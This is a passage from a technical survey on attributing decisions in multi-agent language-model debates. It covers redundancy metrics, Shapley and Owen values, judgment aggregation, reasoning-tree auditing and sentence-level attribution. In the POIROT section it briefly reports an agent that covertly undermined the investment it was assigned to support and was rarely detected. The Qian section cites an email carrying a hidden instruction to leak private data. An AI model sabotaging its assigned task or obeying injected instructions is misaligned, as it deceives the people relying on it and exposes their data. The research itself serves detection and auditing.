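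He measured the overlap in two ways. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.888. Effective rank estimates how many separate directions the embeddings cover. If σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, which measure its extent in each direction, and pⱼ is each one's share of their sum, the effective rank is

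exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

With three agents, it ranges from 1 to 3. Patel measured 2.17 and concludes that such a group has about as much diversity as two independent lines of reasoning.

The figure of two depends on the formula. Suppose three embeddings of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.888 with one another. Their singular values are 1.67, 0.33 and 0.33, which give an effective rank of 2.22, close to Patel's result. But the square of a singular value measures the variation in its direction, and about 93% of the variation lies in a single direction. Using squared values in the same formula would give 1.37, though neither 2.22 nor 1.37 is a count of independent votes.

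The measurements also depend on the embedding model. A different one gave a similarity of 0.908 and an effective rank of 2.09, although Patel used only 50 questions for that comparison. Solutions to the same problem will resemble one another whatever their quality, and Patel concedes that embedding similarity partly reflects a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. He studied only one family of models, in groups of three. Within those limits, the result was stable, with similarities of 0.877 to 0.888 in two runs.

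High average similarity doesn't rule out factions. If four agents form two factions of two, with a similarity of 0.95 within each faction and 0.85 between agents in different factions, the average is 0.883, slightly below Patel's figure, even though the group is clearly divided. To look for factions, an analyst has to compare the similarities of individual pairs of agents, preferably after subtracting the group's mean embedding. If all the pairs are then about equally similar, the analyst should report no factions, even if a clustering program sorts the agents into groups.

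Shared errors are a more direct sign of redundancy, provided the analyst knows the correct answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, without discussion. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that Batra and colleagues used for debates gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Agents from different companies can therefore agree on wrong answers without forming a faction or even communicating.

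### The data each method needs

The methods differ most in what an analyst has to record, and the researchers' own tests give a rough idea of how much.

| Method | What to record | Amount used in tests | Tested on language models in discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow mode | An embedding of every message, in order | About ten simulated debates or more | No |
| Mutual-information graph | Every agent's hidden states | 150 to 200 samples per graph | No |
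| Agreement graph | Contacts and votes in every round | 50 runs per configuration | Yes, with open-weight models |
| Similarity of reasoning | The text of each agent's reasoning | 50 to 100 questions | Only before the agents read one another |
| Shared errors | Each agent's answers and the correct ones | 1,000 items per dataset | No, the models answered separately |

For a group of closed models, an analyst can use every method except the mutual-information graph. The agreement graph is the easiest to build from ordinary logs, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test it on closed models. It is also less informative when every agent reads every message, because the agents then don't choose whom to contact.

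The analyst can record the hidden states of open models, but one debate provides only one sample per round, far too few to estimate mutual information. Combining debates about different questions would supply more samples but bring back the problem of shared inputs, because all the agents' states would change with the question.

A better design is to run the debate at least 150 times on the same question. In round 0 the agents answer separately, so random variation in one agent's answers across runs should be unrelated to variation in another's, and the graph should show no factions. If factions appear in later rounds, they must come from the messages. Even then, agents A and B could seem closely linked only because both reacted to agent C.

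## Measuring what each agent or faction contributed by changing it

Records of who agreed with whom can suggest factions, but they don't show what an agent or faction contributed to the decision. To measure that, an analyst changes something and checks whether the decision changes too. The final ballots are the easiest things to change. In the running example, A voted to approve the claim, and B, C, D and E voted to reject it.

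### Recounting the ballots

Leave-one-out attribution changes or removes one agent while keeping the others the same. In this example, the group rejects the claim by four votes to one, with only A in favor. Without B, the vote is three to one, and without A it is four to nothing. If one agent switches from rejection to approval, rejection still wins three to two. Leave-one-out therefore gives all five agents a score of zero, although their votes produced the decision.

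Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's 2004 measure, degree of responsibility, avoids this result. A voter's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that voter's ballot decisive. For B, k is 1, because if C had approved the claim, rejection would have led by only three to two and B could have reversed the decision. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E, so each of the four has a responsibility of one half. A has none, because A voted against the decision.

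The four scores of one half add up to two, so they are not shares of the result. The scores also shrink as the majority grows. After round 1, the vote was three to two, so C, D and E were each decisive and had a responsibility of 1. When B later joined them, their scores fell to one half, even though their three votes had already secured the result.

Neither measure accounts for voters that act together. Suppose D and E always vote the same way. The group then has four players: a bloc with two votes, and A, B and C with one each. In the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, players join a coalition one at a time. A player's power is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival completes a majority, here three votes.

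| Bloc's place in the order | Votes before it joins | Votes after | Who completes the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | The next agent |
| Second | 1 | 3 | The bloc |
| Third | 2 | 4 | The bloc |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 | The agent before it |

The bloc takes each place in equally many of the 24 orders, so it has a power of one half. A, B and C split the rest equally, with one sixth each. D and E hold 40% of the votes, but acting together gives them 50% of the power.

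The index describes the voting rule and the blocs, so it would be the same if the group had approved the claim. It also depends heavily on which agents the analyst puts in a bloc. The agreement graph for this debate grouped C with D and E. If those three always vote together, they form a majority, so they have all the power and A and B have none.

### Rerunning the debate

A recount keeps the other ballots fixed, but if the analyst reruns the debate without D, the other agents read different messages and may vote differently. Suppose D's objection persuaded C, and B then followed the majority. Without D, the group might approve the claim by three votes to one. D's message would then have decided the outcome, even though removing only its ballot would not change the result.

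Agents answer partly at random, so one rerun is not enough. Suppose the analyst runs the debate 100 times in each of four conditions. To silence an agent, the analyst hides its messages from the others but still counts its final vote. The results here are invented.

| Agents silenced | Runs that reject the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| E | 70 |
| D | 50 |
| D and E | 10 |

Leave-one-out compares each single change with the unchanged group. It gives D a score of 30 percentage points and E a score of 10. But silencing both lowers the rejection rate by 70 points, which is 30 more than the sum of their scores. D and E partly substitute for each other, because either objection can persuade C when the other is missing.

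The Shapley value includes this joint effect by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Silencing D lowers the rate by 30 points if D is silenced first and by 60, from 70 to 10, if E is silenced first, so D's Shapley value is 45. Silencing E lowers the rate by 10 points if E is silenced first and by 40 if D is, so E's value is 25. The two values add up to the 70-point drop from silencing both agents.

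The Shapley value of agent i is a weighted average of the effects of changing that agent after each possible set S of the other agents has already changed. With n agents, each effect has the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the number of agents in S. This requires 2ⁿ conditions, while leave-one-out requires n + 1, so five agents need 32 conditions instead of six. Applied to the final ballots, the Shapley value gives one quarter to each of the four agents that voted for rejection. Two of them would have to switch to reverse the decision, and each is equally likely to be the second to switch.

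When agents belong to factions, the Owen value may be more suitable. It uses only the orders in which a faction's members come one after another. In the voting-power example, D and E each receive one quarter because each is equally likely to supply the bloc's decisive vote. Without the bloc, each would receive one fifth. The Owen values of a faction's members always add up to the Shapley value the faction would have as a single player. The analyst must know the factions beforehand, for example from hidden states or contact records.

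### Four ways to change an agent

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extensive comparison of these methods. It treats attribution as a game in which the analyst chooses how to change an agent, what to measure, and how much weight to give each set S of agents that have already changed. If ν(S) is the group's expected score after the agents in S have changed, the effect of also changing agent i is ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S). Leave-one-out uses only the effect when S is empty, while the Shapley value gives every size of S the same total weight.

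The experiments used four benchmarks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research questions that require searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each group had four or five GPT-5.4 agents with different roles. The agents worked separately in one layout and exchanged findings as equals in another. In a third, they communicated only with an orchestrator, an additional agent that assigned subtasks and wrote the final answer. The fourth combined the orchestrator with direct exchanges between the other agents.

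| Change | How Lu and colleagues made it | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ran the group without the agent | Fell for 91% of agents across benchmarks and layouts |
| Simulated removal | Asked a language model to predict the result without the agent | Often overestimated |
| Model replacement | Ran the agent on GPT-OSS-120B, with the same role and instructions | Rose for 46% |
| Prompt optimization | Gave the agent improved instructions | Rose for 61% |

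An agent's apparent importance could depend on how it was changed. Removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, more than removing any other agent, but replacing its model changed the rate by −4 to +3 points. The programming groups depended on the Coder, the only agent that could edit the solution. In the two layouts without an orchestrator, removing the Coder lowered the success rate by 62 and 64 points, but improving its instructions raised it by only two or three.

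Removing an agent therefore partly measures whether the system can still work at all without it. This matters less in a debate where every agent can answer the whole question, unless one agent acts as judge.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out found the key agents while using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than methods that test every combination. The reduction was largest for model replacement. For removal, it was only 2.2 to 3.3 times, probably because many of the combinations that leave-one-out skips are small groups that use few tokens. With five agents, testing every combination takes 80 agent runs, 3.2 times the 25 needed for leave-one-out.

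When agents were removed, the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.82. Lu and colleagues also changed agents one after another in ranked order and averaged the success rate across the steps. Across all four kinds of change, the leave-one-out order scored only 0.004 below the Shapley order, and scores were typically around 0.38. This second test tends to show small differences between rankings because every order begins with the original group and ends with all the agents changed. In further experiments with other models, the two methods chose the same top agent in 39 of 47 settings.

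Leave-one-out did worst when agents were interchangeable. In WorkBench, where two agents had the same role and tools, its correlation with Shapley rankings fell to 0.50 when agents worked separately and to 0.10 when they exchanged findings as equals. Debates often use several copies of one model answering the same question, so they resemble these groups more than a programming team with a single Coder. If no single agent seems to have mattered in a debate, the agents may be redundant, so this result alone doesn't show that the debate had no effect.

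Lu and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about factions, because the researchers calculated Owen values using a grouping that separated the orchestrator from the other agents, rather than factions found in the agents' behaviour.

### Asking a model to imagine an agent's absence

Simulating the removal of agents is much cheaper than actually removing them. Testing every combination on PlanCraft cost about $27 per run of the experiment with Lu and colleagues' judge, compared with $705 for real removal. But the judge's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success for groups that failed.

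GPT-5.4, the stronger model, overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, criticise its own prediction or vote over several attempts didn't consistently help.

The judges' rankings were sometimes better than their predictions. When an orchestrator controlled all communication, the rankings' correlation with real removal on PlanCraft was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the judge. Repeating the real removals gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.86, so the best judge was within the ordinary variation between runs. But when agents communicated both through an orchestrator and directly, the judges' correlations were between −0.08 and 0.14. Judges were most accurate for programming agents that worked separately, but in that setting an analyst can predict without a judge that a group without a Coder will fail.

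In an earlier method for debates, Cui and colleagues asked the agents themselves to revise their answers while disregarding one peer. Lu and colleagues tested an outside judge, so their results don't directly measure the accuracy of Cui and colleagues' method. But that method has a similar weakness, because C would have to work out what it would have answered if it had never read D's objection.

### Attribution from a single trace

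Another way to avoid reruns is to trace content through the recorded messages. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start with the points in the final answer that earn credit. A language model traces each point back to the statements that support it and the agents that wrote them, which gives the smallest sets of agents whose contributions are sufficient for the point. An agent that only rephrases another agent's evidence is left out, because the evidence is sufficient without the rephrasing. The Semantic Shapley Value divides the credit among the remaining agents.

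Jiang and colleagues compared these values with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using three agents. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out, and the method made 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation. However, the three agents worked on separate subproblems and never interacted. The researchers chose this design because their proof that the two values match requires such conditions. A debate doesn't meet them, since each agent's answer depends on what it has read.

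Their second experiment is more relevant. In four workflows with specialised roles, such as summarising meetings and applying legal rules, they corrupted or removed each agent and compared the resulting loss in score with the agent's value. The average rank correlation was 0.868 for medium and strong corruption and 0.810 for removal. Some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when corrupted, so the values cannot replace a test of what the group depends on.

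The method is likely to make two errors in the five-agent debate. When Jiang and colleagues examined their worst cases, they found that the method sometimes missed alternative routes to the same result, and D's and E's objections may be such alternatives. The method also follows content, so if B repeats D's argument but switches only to join the majority, D may receive credit for a switch that its argument didn't cause.

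### Agents as auditors

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents involved in a failure to identify its source. Each agent reviews the log, reports on its own behaviour and that of its peers, and votes privately on which component was at fault. The researchers tested three models on small general-purpose teams, a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a group of 12 trading agents. When agents voted without seeing one another's reports, their combined vote was more accurate than a single judge's in all nine combinations of model and system, by up to 50 percentage points.

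Sharing the reports before the vote removed much of this advantage in the trading system, where accuracy fell by 49 points for two of the three models. Many reports mentioned a harmless oddity in a data feed, and agents that read these reports added the analyst responsible for that data to their votes. For one of these models, the share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55%. Agents that audit a debate can therefore conform as debating agents do.

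The comparison with the single judge may be uneven. POIROT combines the votes by selecting the highest-scoring components, and it selects exactly as many as there are faults in the case, a number that an analyst investigating a real failure wouldn't know. The judge had to return its own list and received credit only for an exact match.

The method also has difficulty identifying the kind of agent that matters most in a debate. In one set of cases, an agent assigned to argue for an investment subtly undermined it. The full version of POIROT, in which agents also question one another, identified that agent in only 3 of 51 runs. More fundamentally, the method is designed to identify an agent at fault. If the group was right to reject the claim, no agent is at fault, but the decision still needs an explanation.

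### Masking text and replaying actions

Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, use a kind of removal that takes less computation: they blank out one agent's output and regenerate only the final text. The agent's importance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new text and the original. They tried this on explanations of stock returns for 100 companies, with results from at most two agents in each text. The importance scores didn't add up to the effect of blanking out everything.

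This approach suits a system in which one model combines separate reports, but in a debate, blanking out D's final message leaves D's objection in place wherever C has repeated it. Similarity is also a poor measure of a decision, because a text that approves a claim and one that rejects it can use nearly the same words. Checking whether the decision changed would be better.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) calculate Shapley values for single actions in simulated economies, markets and social networks. They replace some actions with ones that experts consider safe and replay the rest as recorded, so the simulated environment responds to the change but the other agents cannot. In a debate, this would amount to recounting the recorded votes, since C would still switch even after the analyst deleted the objection that persuaded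 it.

### Very large populations

Testing combinations is impossible for a million agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Aumann-Shapley value, which increases every agent's recorded activity from zero to its actual level at the same time. If f is a formula for the group's behaviour and zᵢ is agent i's activity, the agent's share is

φᵢ = zᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂zᵢ)(τz) dτ,

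where z lists everyone's activity and τ rises from 0 to 1. The derivative measures how much f responds to agent i at each stage. For example, if f is the product of two agents' activities, 2 and 3, the first agent's share is 2 × ∫ 3τ dτ = 3. The second agent's share is also 3, and the two add up to f's value of 6.

The calculation took about 9 milliseconds for a million agents, compared with about 15 minutes for a sampled Shapley value. But it needs a smooth f, and a majority vote jumps from one decision to the other. With a smoothed version of the vote, the four agents that rejected the claim would each receive a quarter of the change and A would receive nothing, as with the ordinary Shapley value of the ballots.

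The method is fast because it never reruns anything. The paper explicitly makes no claim of counterfactual causation, because the method divides up a formula applied to recorded data. Generalising from a small, convenient sample is also unsafe. In data from 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky, the top 10% of accounts by followers received 24% of the attribution for one topic. In samples of 100 from the most visible accounts, that figure was 48%.

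### Choosing the intervention, the metric and the number of repeats

For a debate between a few agents, rerunning the debate with a change is still the most direct way to measure a contribution. The analyst should choose a change that matches the claim they want to make about that contribution.

| Claim about D | Change to make |
|---|---|
| D's messages influenced the others | Hide D's messages but count its vote |
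| D's vote was necessary | Keep all the messages and leave out D's ballot |
| The group needed D | Remove D from the start |
| D's model or instructions mattered | Change them and keep D's place in the debate |

Removing D leaves four voters, so the analyst must decide beforehand how to break a two-to-two tie. The other agents wrote their round-0 answers before reading anything from D, so the analyst can keep those answers and rerun only the later rounds, which tests D's effect in the recorded debate. Generating new round-0 answers instead tests D's usual effect when this group considers this question.

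The metric should normally be the share of reruns that reach the recorded decision. Accuracy instead measures whether an agent made the group better. Lu and colleagues found that even two measures of quality can move in opposite directions. They replaced the models of individual agents in a medical system whose specialists discuss a case until they agree, or vote if they cannot. Replacing the specialists' model raised the score for ethical reasoning by six percentage points but slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy. Some of the differences were tiny, such as one point of accuracy on a set of 100 questions.

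A second useful metric is the average number of rejections among the four agents other than D. It can show D's influence even when removing D doesn't change the majority decision.

The analyst should run the unchanged debate first. If the group rejects the claim in only a third of those runs, the recorded decision was an unusual draw, and much of it may have no explanation in any agent's contribution. The number of repeats then depends on the size of the effect that the analyst wants to detect. If the decision occurs with frequency p before a change and q after it, and there are n runs of each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

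1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

In the invented reruns, E's leave-one-out score was 10 points, the difference between rates of 80% and 70%. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error is 12 points, so E may have had no effect. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 570 runs per condition. D's score of 30 points has a margin of 13, so 100 runs are enough to show that D mattered. Lu and colleagues could use three runs per configuration because they averaged over 100 tasks, but an analyst explaining one decision has no other tasks to average over.

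It makes sense to change one agent at a time first, then change together any agents that may be substitutes, such as D and E. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects, the analyst needs Shapley values, or Owen values if the agents belong to known factions. With five agents and 100 runs per condition, testing every combination for Shapley values takes 3,200 debates, compared with 600 for the single changes and a baseline.

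Larger groups require sampling the combinations instead of testing them all. Tang and colleagues compared sampled and exact Shapley values for 20 actions. With 10 samples, the average cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and the simulation. It was at least 0.95 with 100 samples and 0.99 with 1,000. These figures reflect only the error from sampling combinations. Each combination in a debate would also need repeated runs.

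The analyst should report leave-one-out scores alongside Shapley values, which alone can hide how the agents' contributions combined. D and E would each receive half the Shapley credit for a rejection whether either objection was sufficient or the group needed both. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases because silencing one agent changes nothing if either objection was sufficient, but reverses the decision if both were needed.

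## Tracing the decision to a line of reasoning

Rerunning a debate without D shows how much D mattered, but not which of D's points mattered or who else held them. To attribute a decision to a line of reasoning, an analyst has to identify both the steps that led to the decision and the agents that took them. This isn't always possible, because a majority can agree on an answer without agreeing on any reason for it.

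### A majority without a shared reason

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a contract case before three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. A majority of the judges accepts each premise, yet a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

Agents can do the same. Suppose a claim deserves approval only if its source supports it and its arithmetic is correct. Suppose also that only A, D and E from the running example are voting.

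| Agent | Does the source support the claim? | Is the arithmetic correct? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| D | no | yes | no |
| E | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for approval while a majority rejects the claim. This inconsistency, called the discursive dilemma, arises because A and E form the majority on the source, A and D form the majority on the arithmetic, and only A belongs to both. List and Pettit also give an example with three premises in which each premise has majority support but everyone rejects the conclusion.

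The group rejects the claim if it counts votes on the conclusion, but approves it if it counts votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. List and Pettit point out that the group could also keep the rejection and overrule the majority on one of the premises, but these votes give no basis for choosing which one.

Any voting rule that removes the problem has to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Dietrich and List about rules that meet four conditions: they accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, always return a complete and consistent group judgment, decide each proposition using only the votes on that proposition, and respect unanimity. For propositions connected like these, the only such rules copy the judgments of one fixed member. Counting votes on the premises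 avoids this by breaking the third condition, since it ignores the votes on the conclusion.

An accurate explanation of the three-agent decision is that the group rejected the claim by two votes to one, with D objecting to the source and E to the arithmetic, though a majority disagreed with each objection. It would therefore be wrong to write that the group rejected the claim because of its source. D and E agree that at least one condition fails, but that only restates the rejection. The explanation should also include the fact that voting on each premise separately would have led to approval.

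To notice the dilemma, the analyst needs every agent's judgment on every premise, but the debate may not include them all. For example, D may object to the source without ever mentioning the arithmetic. The analyst can ask the agents about each premise after the final vote, when the questions can no longer influence the debate.

### Building a tree of reasons

When the agents' reasons appear only in their messages, the analyst first has to work out which agents gave the same reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, which does this by arranging the agents' written reasoning in a tree. AgentAuditor then uses the tree, instead of a final vote, to choose an answer.

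The program splits each agent's text into steps, each meant to contain one fact, calculation or inference. The first agent's steps form a single path in a tree. The program then compares the next agent's first step with the first steps already in the tree, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold τ, the two steps merge; otherwise, the new step starts its own branch. The program compares each later step in the same way, but only with the steps that directly follow the previous match. It also records which agents' reasoning passed through each point in the tree.

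Suppose that all five final messages in the running example begin by stating the two conditions for approval, and that B and C have adopted D's objection. The tree would then look like this:

- The claim needs a supporting source and correct arithmetic (A, B, C, D, E)
  - The source supports the claim (A)
    - The arithmetic is correct (A): approve
  - The source does not support the claim (B, C, D): reject
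  - The arithmetic is wrong (E): reject

A divergence point is where the tree splits into two or more branches. This tree has one, directly after the shared step. At each divergence point, the program collects the steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. It gives these to an auditor, another language model, which checks the facts, calculations, logic, assumptions and the constraints in the question. The auditor also favours concise reasoning. It chooses a branch, and the process repeats at the next divergence point until the program reaches an answer. The program can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

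Four agents voted to reject the claim, and the tree shows that they did so on two different grounds. Three of the five agents gave the source objection, so a majority shared a reason here. If B had rejected the claim without giving a reason, neither objection would have had a majority.

The procedure treats the branches as competing alternatives, although D's and E's objections could both be right. If the auditor chooses the source branch, the selected path omits E's objection. An analyst who wants to explain the rejection should therefore keep every branch that leads to it. It also helps to record when each agent first gave the reason (for example, D in round 0, C in round 1 and B in round 2), although the order alone doesn't prove that D persuaded the others.

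### How often the auditor finds the right answer

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor in four multi-agent systems, usually with three agents and three rounds. Across four benchmarks (two of competition mathematics, one of school mathematics and one of general exam questions), it scored on average about 3.2 percentage points higher than a majority vote. The gain was smaller when the agents were already accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B on the school mathematics problems (GSM8K), it was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

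The method is most useful when the majority is wrong and a minority has the correct answer. In such cases, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer 65.35% of the time on GSM8K and 81.82% on AMC, one of the competition sets. A majority vote always fails in these cases, and a judge that compared whole traces succeeded 6.70% of the time on GSM8K and 72.73% on AMC. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept its answer 97.28% of the time on GSM8K and 91.67% on AMC. Because the majority was right on 82% to 85% of GSM8K questions, overturning correct majorities alone lowered accuracy there by more than two points.

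Overturning majority votes is risky because the minority is usually wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 686 debates that ended in a two-to-one split between models from different companies, and found that the minority was right in 25.5% of them. Letting a language-model judge read the debates and overturn votes lowered overall accuracy. The paper suggests that the judge shared the debaters' blind spots.

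AgentAuditor's replacements were often wrong too. On two sets of factual questions, the answers it substituted for the majority's were correct 25.8% of the time (MuSiQue) and 38.8% of the time (TriviaQA). Accuracy still rose because many of the wrong substitutions replaced answers that were already wrong. The reported rates imply about 50 substitutions for every 100 MuSiQue questions on which the agents disagreed. About 13 of these corrected an error, about six replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest didn't affect accuracy.

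The auditor's choice also depended somewhat on the order of the branches. Shuffling them changed 11.9% of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA but barely affected overall accuracy. This matters more for explaining a single decision than for measuring average accuracy, so the analyst should repeat the audit with the branches in different orders before calling one branch the best supported.

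### The best branch may not be the cause

Suppose the auditor finds that the source supports the claim and the arithmetic is correct, so it chooses A's branch. Those findings are a good reason to approve the claim, but they don't explain why four agents rejected it. If the auditor instead chooses the source objection, the analyst learns that the objection is convincing but still doesn't know whether it convinced B and C. B may have followed the majority and then repeated D's argument, since the reasons an agent writes may not be the ones that produced its answer.

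AgentAuditor's better accuracy doesn't show which arguments influenced the decision, because accuracy only measures whether the selected answer is correct. An argument can be correct without having influenced anyone. Yang and colleagues warn that structured auditing can make a decision look more reliable than it is.

If the system itself used AgentAuditor to make the decision, the auditor's choices at the divergence points determined the outcome, and the analyst can report them as causes. The number of agents on each branch may still have influenced those choices, because the auditor's instructions include it. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples meant to stop it from simply following the larger group. The analyst can test whether this worked in a particular case by rerunning the auditor without the agent counts.

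If the group voted, the tree is more useful as a list of reasons to test. The analyst can keep D in the debate but delete the source objection from every message before the other agents read it, then rerun the later rounds. If this lowers the rejection rate as much as silencing D, D's influence probably came from that objection. Deleting it only from D's messages would be a weaker test, because another agent might raise the same point.

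### How the merging threshold changes the tree

The tree's branches depend on how similar two steps must be for the program to merge them. Suppose the program first adds D's message, which contains the objection "The cited source does not support the claim". The other agents' corresponding steps have these made-up similarities to D's objection.

| Agent | Step | Similarity to D's step |
|---|---|---|
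| B | The source does not back up the claim | 0.92 |
| A | The cited source supports the claim | 0.85 |
| C | The source gives a different figure | 0.75 |
| E | The arithmetic is wrong | 0.45 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that these similarities stay the same as steps merge with D's, and that no other steps are similar enough to merge with one another. The threshold then determines which agents appear to share a reason.

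| Threshold τ | Groups of agents after the shared first step |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | A; B; C; D; E |
| 0.90 | B and D; A; C; E |
| 0.80 | A, B and D; C; E |
| 0.70 | A, B, C and D; E |
| 0.40 | A, B, C, D and E |

At 0.95, the four agents that rejected the claim seem to have four different reasons. At 0.80, A seems to agree with B and D about the source, although A wrote the opposite. The tree would separate A from them only at the next step, where A turns to the arithmetic, so the analyst would place the disagreement at the wrong step.

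No similarity threshold groups B, C and D correctly, because A's step is more similar to D's than C's is, even though A's contradicts D's. Someone has to check that the steps in each group make the same point.

Yang and colleagues searched for a threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 and chose their settings by performance on validation questions. The threshold that leads to the most correct answers may not group reasons correctly. An analyst should therefore build the tree with several thresholds and report an attribution to a line of reasoning only if it doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

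The order of the steps matters too. If one agent checks the source before the arithmetic and another does the reverse, they start on separate branches. The program never merges branches, so the two agents seem to reason differently even if they make the same points.

### Which sentence made an agent's answer more likely

A tree groups what the agents wrote, but an analyst may also want to know which of the messages an agent read affected its answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, estimate this for a single agent from its trajectory, the ordered record of what it read and did. They reveal the trajectory to the model one part at a time and calculate how likely the model is to produce the recorded action after each part. If a is the action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the parts revealed so far, the gain from part i is

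gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

In the running example, the action could be C's switch to rejection in round 1. The probabilities here are invented.

| Last part revealed to C | Probability that C rejects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The question and C's own round-0 answer | 0.20 | – |
| A's message | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| B's message | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| D's message | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| E's message | 0.60 | 0.22 |

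D's message has by far the largest gain because it makes rejection four times as likely. But C received all four messages at once, and their order in the prompt is arbitrary. If E's message came before D's, E's message might get most of the gain. The analyst can average each message's gain over all 24 orders, which gives its Shapley value. This takes 16 calculations, one for each possible set of messages, if the messages within a set always appear in the same order.

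Qian and colleagues then score the sentences in the most influential parts. They add two quantities for each sentence s. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls when they remove the sentence, which measures whether the sentence was necessary. The second is the log-probability given only that sentence minus the log-probability given the full context, which measures whether it was sufficient. The full-context terms cancel, leaving

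score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything except s).

Suppose C rejects the claim with probability 0.40 after reading only D's sentence about the source, and with probability 0.16 after reading everything up to D's message except that sentence. The score is ln(0.40/0.16) = 0.92. If D makes the same point twice, each sentence scores lower, because removing one leaves the other in place.

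The researchers tested the method on eight trajectories produced by Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an email contained a hidden instruction to leak private data, and the method scored that instruction highest. Across the test cases, the top-ranked sentence was among those chosen by human annotators 93.75% of the time (15 of 16), compared with 81.25% (13 of 16) when the researchers only removed sentences. This is a small difference of two cases.

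The five annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have driven the action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. This test shows that people find the method's explanations plausible, not that the explanations are faithful. The probabilities are better evidence of faithfulness because they show how the model responds when its input changes.

In a debate, C's recorded action includes its written argument as well as its vote, so a peer that used similar phrases could raise the probability of C's wording without affecting its decision. An analyst can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of the vote alone. The analyst also has to repeat the procedure for each agent that switched, since B's switch might depend on C's message, for example, and C's message on D's. The method needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which companies often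 don't provide for closed models.

### Tracing each clause of a negotiated text

Some groups produce a document rather than a vote, and different agents may be responsible for different parts of it. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, simulated negotiations between three Flemish parties after the 2019 election. They trained one agent per party on that party's manifesto. A fourth agent, the formateur, drafted a coalition agreement on 22 policy topics and revised it over four rounds.

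Another language model then compared each clause in the final agreement with the manifestos and the parties' opening positions. It put each clause in one of five categories, which determined how many points the party behind the clause received.

| Origin of the clause | Points | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| From a manifesto and still intact | 3 | 43.7% |
| From a manifesto but weakened | 2 | 13.7% |
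| A combination of different manifesto proposals | 1 for each party named | 13.7% |
| In an opening position but no manifesto | 0 | 6.8% |
| In neither | 0 | 22.1% |

N-VA, the largest party, received an average of 40.0% of the points, followed by CD&V with 31.8% and Open Vld with 28.2%. The ranking was the same in all three simulations. More than a fifth of the clauses had no traceable origin, and giving them no points is more honest than assigning each one to the nearest party.

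The points are somewhat arbitrary. As Van Mulders and colleagues argue, any decreasing weights would preserve the order of influence for individual clauses, but different weights can change the ranking of parties. A party with ten intact clauses has 30 points and one with 12 weakened clauses has 24. If a weakened clause were worth 2.9 points instead of 2, the second party would lead with 34.8. Van Mulders and colleagues leave testing different weights to future work.

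Lineage also reveals little about why a clause survived, because the method compares only the beginning and end of the negotiation. N-VA's proposals may have survived because its agent argued well, but the formateur also ran on N-VA's trained model and received figures for each party's voting power. An analyst could separate these explanations by rerunning the negotiation with another party's model as formateur.

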